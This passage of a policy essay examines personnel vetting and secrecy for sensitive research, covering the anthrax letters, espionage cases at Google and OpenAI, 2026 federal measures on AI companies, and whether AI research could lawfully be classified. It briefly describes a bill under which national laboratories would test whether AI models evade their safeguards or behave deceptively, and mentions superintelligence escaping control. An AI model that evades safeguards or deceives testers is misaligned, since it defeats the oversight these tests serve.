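The choice of classification protects researchers because classifying research is expensive and officials have to justify it. A vague category of sensitive information would have been much cheaper, and officials would probably have used it more often. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a "milestone" that scientists had fought hard for.

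The directive's protection has three limits. Officials can still restrict unclassified research where a statute allows it, such as the export control laws or the Atomic Energy Act. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that this left the administration a loophole. The directive also excludes proprietary research, so it does not protect a company that keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons. Finally, because the directive is a presidential policy, a later president can replace it without asking Congress.

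No president has done so. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that its principles "largely govern federal research policy today". It also describes a 2024 review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on security. JASON concluded that the principles were still valid, even though civilian technology had become more important to the military, universities had moved closer to industry and China was challenging American leadership in technology and the economy.

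### Checking researchers' foreign ties

The government has instead put more controls on researchers. Under current policy, most fundamental research stays open, but agencies ask who else pays the scientists, where they hold appointments and whom they work with.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, still uses Directive 189's definition of fundamental research. Its *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) bars universities from using the department's money for research with any organisation on a long set of government lists, or with equipment from such an organisation. The lists include Chinese military companies and organisations under American sanctions. The department also refuses to fund anyone taking part in what the law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, such as one that pays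 a scientist to transfer unpublished work.

A professor with a grant from the department can therefore publish everything she finds about a new alloy, but she can't do the funded work with a friend at a listed Chinese university. If the two wrote a paper together three years ago, officials must look for ways to reduce the risk before funding her, but they aren't supposed to reject her proposal just because of the paper.

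The National Science Foundation plans a similar ban for the 2027 fiscal year. In *Protecting American Innovation*, Keiser (2026) told a House committee that the foundation had also begun to review proposals for security risks, starting with quantum science in 2025. Reviewers check researchers' foreign appointments and whether their disclosures are complete, and consider how foreign governments might use the research. Keiser said the foundation had terminated 20 awards and suspended 72 after referrals from its inspector general. Those referrals can involve misspent money or undisclosed support, so the figures don't measure how much research foreign governments obtained.

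In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran by the end of the month or risk losing federal funding. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that some had cut foreign ties by October to comply. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls American research "open" but proposes automated vetting of research proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of agency-funded projects.

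These checks are much lighter than a security clearance. Nobody interviews a professor's neighbours or asks about her debts, and foreign citizens can still do most of the research. But in universities the checks cover far more people than clearances do, and a university that fears for its funding may cut ties that the rules allow. McKenzie reports in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026) that research groups warned the National Science Foundation's proposed limits could complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. By December the foundation had dropped some of its most controversial proposals for grants, but research groups were still pressing it to revise its security policies.

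### Biologists and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded with laws covering everyone with access to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as dangerous. A university or company must register its laboratory, and the FBI must carry out a security risk assessment of each person before they can work with the agents.

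The FBI checks the person's details and fingerprints against government databases. It looks for specific disqualifying facts, including a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use, a past commitment to a mental institution and suspected links to terrorism. It does not judge the person's character. Citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism are also ineligible unless they are permanent residents. Other foreigners can qualify, so a Chinese biologist who cannot hold a Q clearance may still work with anthrax. The FBI repeats the assessment every three years.

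The assessment would not have kept out Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI eventually blamed for the letters. He had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since about 1980, and had helped the FBI examine the evidence. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his care. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone. No court tested that conclusion, and a scientific panel found in 2011 that the laboratory evidence was consistent with his flask as the source but could not prove it.

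If the FBI was right, the attacker was Ivins, a trusted expert who already had permission to handle the weapon he used. He kept his access for years after the FBI assessments began. Investigators later found a history of serious mental health problems, which a search for criminal convictions would not have revealed. Colleagues and supervisors were better placed to notice that something was wrong.

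### The advice against a nuclear-style programme

The Ivins case led officials to consider a reliability programme like those for people who handle nuclear weapons. In December 2008 a working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, discussed applying one to everyone who needed an FBI assessment. Kasper (2008) said in *NSABB Working Group on Personnel Reliability* that the ideal programme would reduce the risk of theft or deliberate release without impeding science.

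The board's members found it hard to keep select agents secure without deterring responsible researchers. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, Keim (2009) warned that a burdensome programme could be "a powerful disincentive" to these researchers, while weak security would leave the country exposed to people who wanted to misuse the agents. Driving researchers away would also harm security, because the same scientists develop the vaccines and tests that a country needs after an attack.

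Imperiale reports in *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* that many of the people the board consulted opposed a two-person rule, under which nobody could work with a dangerous agent alone. The rule makes sense for a nuclear weapon, which technicians handle on a few planned occasions. But a biologist may have to tend cultures every day, including weekends, and the second person would need the same training and face the same risk of infection.

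In May 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a formal national personnel reliability programme in its report *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*. It favoured strengthening existing checks and encouraging laboratories to take more responsibility for their staff. The board saw too little evidence that the programme's extra measures could predict who would misuse a pathogen. Psychological tests face the same difficulty as the polygraph because attackers are so rare.

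The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) focused more on what happens after a person gains access. Its committee noted that people in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had passed screening, and considered how laboratories could monitor employees' behaviour and help them manage problems.

The government eventually adopted a stricter version of this approach for a short list of agents. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous ones, and rules issued in 2012 placed these in a category called Tier 1, which includes anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. A laboratory must assess whether a person is suitable before allowing them access to a Tier 1 agent, and must continue to monitor them afterwards. It also needs a procedure for employees to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.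 The FBI still checks its databases, but the employer makes the broader judgement of suitability and has considerable freedom in how it does so.

This arrangement spares most biologists the heaviest checks and leaves the checking to people who know the employee. But an employer may hesitate to suspend a valuable scientist, and standards can vary between laboratories. Nobody can easily tell whether the arrangement has prevented an attack.

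It also depends on people's willingness to report problems, which other rules can discourage. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, proposed a wider biosafety policy that would require laboratories to publish the names of researchers involved in incidents. Gigi Gronvall, a health security expert at Johns Hopkins University, expected resistance because researchers who fear harassment might not report incidents, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026).

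## Vetting in AI companies and the federal measures of 2026

Frontier AI companies check and monitor their employees, much as laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens do. But the companies largely decide for themselves whom to check and what to look for, while the laboratories follow federal rules. In June 2026 President Trump made it possible for the federal government to help with vetting, and a week later the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign employees' access to two of Anthropic's models.

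### What the companies say

Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) promised to invest in "insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights and to treat those weights as core intellectual property, but the promise did not mention algorithmic secrets.

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Strict vetting could mean anything from a careful search of court records to interviews with an applicant's former neighbours.

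Anthropic's job advertisement for an *Insider Risk Investigator* gives more detail about the monitoring. The investigator responds to automated alerts, searches records of employees' activity on the company's systems, interviews employees, and watches for outsiders who target staff. Anthropic prefers candidates who know counterintelligence and the methods of state-backed attackers, and it offers $245,000 to $305,000 a year. The advertisement does not list citizenship or a security clearance as a requirement.

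This monitoring resembles the continuous vetting of people with Q clearances, but it draws on different records. The government's automated checks cover arrests, debts and foreign travel, most of which a private employer can't track. Anthropic can see which files an employee opened this morning. Its records are therefore better for detecting that someone is copying files, while the government's are more useful for noticing that an employee has a new reason to sell them.

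Anthropic also warned investors about infiltration before it listed its shares in November 2026. In its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, it wrote that it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It added that state-backed groups and competitors might pressure employees after they joined. Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had already happened, not just as one of the many possible risks that companies have good legal reasons to list in such filings. Nextgov, a federal technology news site, reported in December that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs.

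A clearance investigation would stop many of these applicants, but it is an expensive way to do it. Meeting applicants in person and calling their former employers would probably expose most of them much sooner. Neither method would help with an honest employee who comes under pressure a year after joining.

OpenAI's public statements are more general. It told the Financial Times that it protects its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". A spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and foreign states. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became OpenAI's head of corporate security in August 2025. The company's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director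 of the CIA.

### What journalists have reported

The Financial Times described the companies' offices in November 2026, citing a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles, closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and separated its public and private meeting rooms. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park, California, that other employees can't enter, and Constantin notes that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

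At Meta, a high rank doesn't give someone access, just as a Q clearance doesn't entitle a weapons scientist to see every design. But a closed building protects secrets only if the people inside keep them off shared computer systems.

OpenAI's systems were fairly open for years, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the matter. Employees began complaining about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects they did not work on. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. Some employees thought a foreign government could easily learn about OpenAI's technology. They took their concerns to senior managers and the board, and some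 came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

OpenAI disputes how much was exposed. It says that much of its most sensitive work is stored separately under strict access rules, and that the shared store doesn't contain model weights or all of its code. The size and complexity of the shared code may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. According to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026, which suggests it accepted that its security needed improvement.

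Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Former employees may judge a company harshly, but the pressure DePue described is real, and the nuclear laboratories did not face it in the same form. Los Alamos raced against Germany, but it had no commercial rival that could take its customers while its scientists waited for permission. Without need-to-know restrictions, a company has to trust everyone who can read its code, so one bad hire can do far more damage.

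### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. According to the Justice Department, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models in its data centres. Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign state, and seven counts of trade secret theft.

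A clearance requirement would have excluded Ding without an investigation, because clearances are for U.S. citizens. It would also have excluded every other engineer at Google who was a Chinese citizen. A similar investigation by Google that was open to foreigners would probably have found nothing decisive in 2019. Investigators would have seen Ding's ties to China, but many honest colleagues had such ties too, and he did not start copying files until three years later.

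The rules for people who already hold clearances would have had a better chance of exposing Ding. They require people to report foreign travel, and he spent several months in China while he was setting up his business. If he had not reported the trip, travel records could have revealed it. Still, Google was in the best position to notice the copying. As with Wen Ho Lee's tapes, a computer system that blocked the transfers would have protected the files without anyone having to decide whether he was trustworthy.

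### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in a conference room for executives. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. AsiaOne reports that a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with him and wanted him to join a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. The allegations remain unproven, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

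As a foreign citizen, Alfozan could not have held an ordinary clearance either. If OpenAI had applied the clearance guidelines to him anyway, his contact with the royal would have mattered most. An official would have wanted to know what the royal was asking for, but would have depended on Alfozan to report the contact. Officials would also have had to pick out his report from many similar ones, because companies and governments around the world are trying to recruit AI researchers.

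The alleged searches were a more specific sign, and they took place on the company's own systems. But an engineer might look up an executive's travel plans for innocent reasons, and the searches look more suspicious now than they would have before anyone found a recorder.

### Three dismissed safety researchers

That same month, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety.

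Both accounts could be true. Researchers who think their employer is ignoring a danger may break its rules to draw attention to it, and a company may enforce its rules more eagerly against critics. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what the information was and what the three did with it.

A clearance holder facing the same accusation would have more protection, including the right to a hearing, but the penalty could also be heavier. Someone OpenAI dismisses can apply to a competitor, whereas a researcher who lost a clearance could not work at any frontier company if they all required one. A breach of the rules could then become a way to remove someone whose advice was unwelcome, as in Oppenheimer's case.

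Insider-risk teams already face a smaller version of this problem, because an employee who copies documents for a regulator or a journalist leaves much the same traces as one who copies them for a foreign government.

### A proposal to bar foreign staff

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Trump administration officials had suggested going much further than the companies' own checks by barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Companies objected, and the idea was left out of the executive order on AI that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, according to Just Security. That order concentrates on computer security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that it gave officials 30 days to prioritize the cybersecurity of national security systems and the Defense Department's networks.

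A ban would have kept Ding and Alfozan away from frontier models if they counted as foreign under its terms, but it would have done nothing about disloyal Americans, such as most of the wartime atom spies.

### An offer of help, then a licence requirement

On June 5 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. One paragraph required the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships within 120 days with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and better protection for data centres.

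This wording doesn't require any vetting. A company can decline a partnership, and an agency can offer one unrelated to staff. Trump also didn't specify what the help would be. An agency might check a company's new hires against intelligence files, advise the company's own investigators or carry out whole investigations. The file checks would probably add the most, since the government knows things about foreign intelligence services that no private employer can find out.

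In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could withhold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on access. That would protect the government's sources, but an employee could lose a job over evidence that even the employer had never seen.

A week later, the Commerce Department took a very different approach. Its letter of June 12 required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any country or giving any foreign person access to them. Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. Releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa had used one of the models in Anthropic's San Francisco office, Anthropic would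 have been exporting it to Canada.

Employers in other industries have dealt with deemed exports for decades. They apply for a separate licence for each foreign employee who needs one, submit the employee's résumé so that officials can judge the risk, and keep the employee away from the controlled work while they wait for an answer. The requirement usually applies to particular technical information, some of which can be shared with citizens of partner countries without a licence. The June letter, by contrast, covered two entire models and every foreign country.

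It also applied according to legal status, without considering anyone's debts, contacts or conduct. It exempted a Chinese engineer with a green card but covered a Canadian engineer without one, even if the Canadian had a clean record. The clearance system is stricter about status, because it also excludes permanent residents, but it then examines the individual.

Anthropic suspended the models because it could not screen users by nationality. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Set to Meet Trump Officials Over AI Security Concerns* (2026) called the directive "unprecedented" and reported that the company's executives planned to meet officials in Washington on June 15. The department lifted the requirement on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began restoring access. Just Security points out that the resolution applied only to those two models, so the department could still send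 any company a similar letter about its next model. An AI company hiring a foreign researcher has to account for that possibility, even if the researcher passes the company's own vetting.

### After the 120 days

The memorandum's deadline for forming partnerships passed on October 3. By then, no agency seems to have announced a partnership under the memorandum or said that it had begun helping to vet AI researchers. Some of the work may be secret, since Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days.

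Four days before the deadline, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and give a board committee oversight of the results. The accord is voluntary, and these measures concern models, not the vetting of employees. They may increase the number of insiders, since an outside auditor can't judge a company's controls without seeing some of what they protect.

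The clearest public sign of cooperation came on December 8, when the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" and that it was working with the companies against the threat (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement fits what Trump asked for in June, but it mentions neither the memorandum nor vetting. The agency could help protect people by warning them how foreign agents approach researchers, without investigating anyone.

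The NSA has also said little about its other dealings with the companies. It did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The agency also has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models. In August its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA could therefore be helping some companies to vet their staff without the public or the staff knowing.

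### Proposals in Congress

Congress has paid more attention to AI models than to the people who build them. One exception is a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets rules for the intelligence agencies. According to ClearanceJobs, the provision calls for an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft and espionage. The playbook would cover insider threats and clearance adjudications as well as cybersecurity and the protection of model weights, and the Director of National Intelligence would consult AI developers.

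ClearanceJobs expects demand for AI specialists with clearances to surge, but it is a recruitment site for cleared workers and has an interest in predicting this. The playbook, as described, is guidance and would not compel a private AI company to vet its researchers.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of these central provisions involves vetting a company's employees. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would presumably go through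 federal vetting first, so they might be more thoroughly checked than the companies' own researchers.

Senator Cotton's proposed ban on Chinese citizens would apply to the national laboratories and leave private AI companies alone.

### AI staff who already hold clearances

Some employees of AI companies hold clearances because they work on government systems. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, it said that its cleared engineers would help the government use the models and that cleared safety researchers would also be involved. The number of people with such clearances does not appear to be public.

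The nuclear weapons laboratories also use commercial AI models. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer called Venado for national security research, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Congress has provided $150 million for the Energy Department's laboratories to develop AI models with industry. A company engineer who needs Restricted Data for such a project must have a Q or L clearance, like any other contractor.

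Many people on the laboratories' AI projects may never need a security clearance. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, but they often train AI models and prepare data in less restricted environments. CSIS warns that a hacker looking for commercial AI secrets in those environments might also learn something about nuclear work. It recommends strict approval and identity checks for anyone who wants to use a planned system for sharing the laboratories' scientific data.

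More AI researchers may need clearances, because NSPM-11 also calls for a reserve of experts from outside government who can help agencies with national security problems. Their clearances would cover the government's secrets, as clearances do now. An OpenAI engineer needs a clearance to help a weapons scientist run a model on Restricted Data, but the engineer's colleagues don't need one to design that model or to know how to build the next one.

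## What classifying AI research would require

A security clearance gives a person access to a defined body of secrets, but American law does not define one for AI research. Under the executive orders on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, commissioned or otherwise controls. They therefore cannot classify a training method that OpenAI's staff invent with OpenAI's money. To require clearances for such work, the government would need to create and define a category like Restricted Data.

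### Drafting an AI version of Restricted Data

Any definition would have to settle whether it covers cases like these. Engineers at a frontier company find a way to train a model with a tenth of the computing power. A university neuroscientist publishes a paper on how brains learn from a few examples and suggests that computers could do the same. A safety team develops a technique that makes models follow instructions more reliably and finds that it also makes them more capable.

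The simplest approach is to copy the Atomic Energy Act and restrict *all data concerning the design, training or use of advanced AI models*. This covers the training method, the safety technique, textbooks, university courses, a blogger's tips on writing prompts, and probably the neuroscientist's paper. Such broad wording caused less trouble in 1946 because the government already controlled nearly all nuclear research and because an atomic weapon is a distinct kind of object. An "advanced" model differs from an ordinary one only by a threshold that somebody has to choose.

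Congress could instead set a numerical test, restricting *any unpublished method that at least halves the computing power needed to train a general-purpose model to a given level of performance*. This would exclude the neuroscientist's work and easily cover the tenfold saving. But the engineers can't know how much a method saves until they test it at scale, because some methods save far more in large training runs than in small ones. Whether a method was secret from birth would therefore depend on an experiment that nobody had yet run. A developer could also stay under the limit by combining smaller improvements. Ten methods that each save 21 percent would together reduce the computing power needed about tenfold, but none of them would qualify.

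A safety technique would qualify for classification if it improved a model as much as doubling the computing power would. This could easily happen, since reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both more obedient and more useful. A company could then be committing a crime by telling its competitors how to make their models safer.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines restricted research as work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing power required, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. It exempts research on specific applications, such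 as medical diagnosis and climate modelling.

The tenfold saving clearly falls within this definition. The neuroscientist's case is much less clear, because the treaty also covers approaches to AI other than machine learning, some of which might need far less computing power. Deciding whether her paper materially advances superintelligence would require a forecast, and experts would disagree about it. She would need an answer because the treaty would forbid teaching or publishing prohibited research. The safety technique improves general-purpose models, so the exemption for applications doesn't cover it. An international body would decide which restricted research governments should monitor and which they should ban, and could revise the definition as the field changed. It could let the safety team continue, but the team might have to ask first.

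A narrower law could restrict only *unpublished methods that an official has listed, developed at companies that train models above a set amount of computing power*. The official could list the tenfold saving, release the safety technique and leave the neuroscientist's work unrestricted. The law would not cover the same training method if a university group found it first, which could happen, since about half the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100 chips. Companies would also have a reason to describe capabilities research as safety work. Nothing would be born secret, because an official would have to list a method before the law restricted it. Still, this draft fits most easily with a clearance system, because an employer could identify the listed methods and the employees who need them.

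### Nuclear secrets in a model's answers

The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to nuclear information that an AI model produces, whether or not research on the model is classified. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, considers a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb. On the born-secret reading, the instructions are Restricted Data even if the model assembled them from public sources, much as the government argued about the article in the Progressive case. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that the developer would be liable for communicating them. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" break the Act, so the government might try to block a model's release.

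How the law treats a model may depend on whether its weights are published or kept on a company's own servers. If anyone can extract nuclear secrets from published weights, the weights may be Restricted Data. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would count. The Atomic Energy Act bars people without clearances from Restricted Data, so if a model's weights fell into that category, most of the engineers who built it could no longer lawfully work on it.

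The argument is weaker on the developer's state of mind. The Act's heavy penalties depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe, and a developer may not have wanted such an answer. Zhang and Henderson respond that Judge Warren inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information, and that AI companies' public warnings about nuclear risks could count against them. A court that accepted this would punish the companies that had been most open about the danger. It would also rely on a preliminary ruling by one trial judge.

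If the Act does apply, it could override some state laws. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that their models helped to create. According to Zhang and Henderson, the Act has no savings clause, a provision that preserves the states' powers, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority over nuclear information. Under this argument, states could still regulate models that help people make biological weapons.

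A bill now in Congress would have the government test models for these risks. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced the ATOMIC Act (U.S. Congress, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, 2026) in July, and it went to the House science committee (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026). Scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories would check whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade their safeguards or behave deceptively. The bill covers developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). The programme would last seven years, with a first report to Congress due within one year. Deseret News reports that the bill counts generating Restricted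 Data as an "AI nuclear incident". An aide to Maloy told the newspaper that testing is "not putting guardrails on" AI, and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later.

The laboratories are well placed to check what AI models reveal about nuclear weapons, because their scientists with Q clearances can tell whether a model's description of a warhead is right. The company that owns the model can't, because its staff lack clearances and the Energy Department neither confirms nor denies such information. But if the scientists told the company which answers to block, they would reveal which answers were accurate, so the engineers who fixed the model might need clearances too. Those clearances would protect the government's nuclear secrets but not the company's training methods.

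### Why Congress would have to pass a law

Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency has the power to classify private AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it ruled that a vague phrase in the Clean Air Act did not allow the Environmental Protection Agency to push power companies from coal to other energy sources. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a court would almost certainly regard control of AI research as a major question.

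President Biden used the Defense Production Act as the basis for part of his 2023 executive order on AI, and no one challenged that use in court before President Trump revoked the order. Mark and Scher think the Act is a poor basis for classification because Congress wrote it to help the government obtain supplies for national defence, not to stop people from sharing information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions the Invention Secrecy Act as another possible precedent. That Act applies only to inventors who seek patents, so an AI company could avoid it by keeping its methods secret.

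The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that officials may act without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's letter to Anthropic relied on existing export law but treated a model itself as controlled technology for the first time. The article also reports that a customer sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

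A new law might still work too slowly. An agency that wanted to write a significant rule would normally send it to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, take public comments for 30 to 60 days, revise the rule and send it back for up to another 90. These steps can take eight months, not counting the time spent writing and revising. By the RAND figure, better methods halve the computing power a model needs in about the same time, so a threshold could be out of date by the time it took effect. If the agency also needed companies to fill in forms, getting them approved could take more than 200 days.

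Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. The procedures already have exceptions for military matters and emergencies, and a 2012 survey found that agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. Congress could also avoid much of the delay by putting a born-secret definition in the law itself, as it did in 1946, but then it would have to get the definition right.

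### What the government would have to prove in court

Even with a clear law, the government would have to defend the restrictions under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher point out that a classification label doesn't stop publication by itself. To stop a researcher who had never promised secrecy from publishing, the government would have to ask a judge for an order, which would be a classic prior restraint. Under the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, it would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

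In the Progressive case, the government could point to what hydrogen bombs do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and warned that there might not be one before a case reached the Supreme Court. The government would have difficulty meeting the test for the tenfold saving, because publishing the method hurts nobody directly. Someone would have to obtain the chips, train a model and then lose control of it or use it to do harm. The government could more easily prove that the damage would be irreparable, since nobody can take back a published idea. It would have a better case against a paper that explained how to make an existing model design a biological weapon.

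Prosecuting a researcher after publication would be difficult too. A public trial can reveal more of the secret, so officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline, which an agency can't impose on someone who doesn't work for it.

The closest precedent for AI methods concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project and wanted to publish the code and a paper about it. American arms export rules required a licence, so he sued. In 1996 a federal district court in California agreed that his code was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Neither ruling binds other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

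Mark and Scher infer from the Bernstein case that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, discuss and teach them in graduate courses. It probably does not protect model weights, because nobody uses them to express ideas to other people. If they are right, the government would have the most legal freedom to restrict weights, which companies can already secure, and the least to restrict algorithmic secrets, which are much harder to keep. The neuroscientist would have a stronger First Amendment claim than the company's engineers, since courts may protect commercial research less than academic work.

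Later courts have often sided with the government when it regulated what software does. In 2008, for instance, a judge let a prosecution for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software go ahead, although the defendant argued that code is speech. Mark and Scher therefore think licensing the release of AI models would be easier to defend than classifying research. A licensing agency would need to set clear standards, decide promptly and justify each refusal, and its decisions would be subject to court review.

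In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The ruling helps the government argue that it can act against uncertain future harms. But it is a limited precedent for classification, because the ban covered only help given to particular groups and left people free to publish the same lessons for everyone.

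Under a clearance system, the government could control what an AI company's cleared staff publish much more easily than what researchers without clearances publish. People who accept clearances agree to keep secrets, and a court is more likely to enforce that agreement than to stop someone who never made one from publishing.

### The case for restricting research

The strongest argument for restricting research comes from people who think superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips will fail without them. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, close to the RAND figure. If that trend continued, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers, which Scher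 and colleagues consider unacceptable even if it were possible.

Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A breakthrough of that size could make a limit on chips ineffective before inspectors noticed.

This argument supports an international ban. An American classification law would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Classification would stop American companies from publishing how they developed superintelligence, but not from developing it.

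A ban would also require a way to catch people who broke it. Scher lists 28 measures governments could use. Eight would help find secret projects, such as rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and sting operations. Twelve apply to known AI companies, including resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices and review of papers before publication. Another five would check how people use chips, and the last three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

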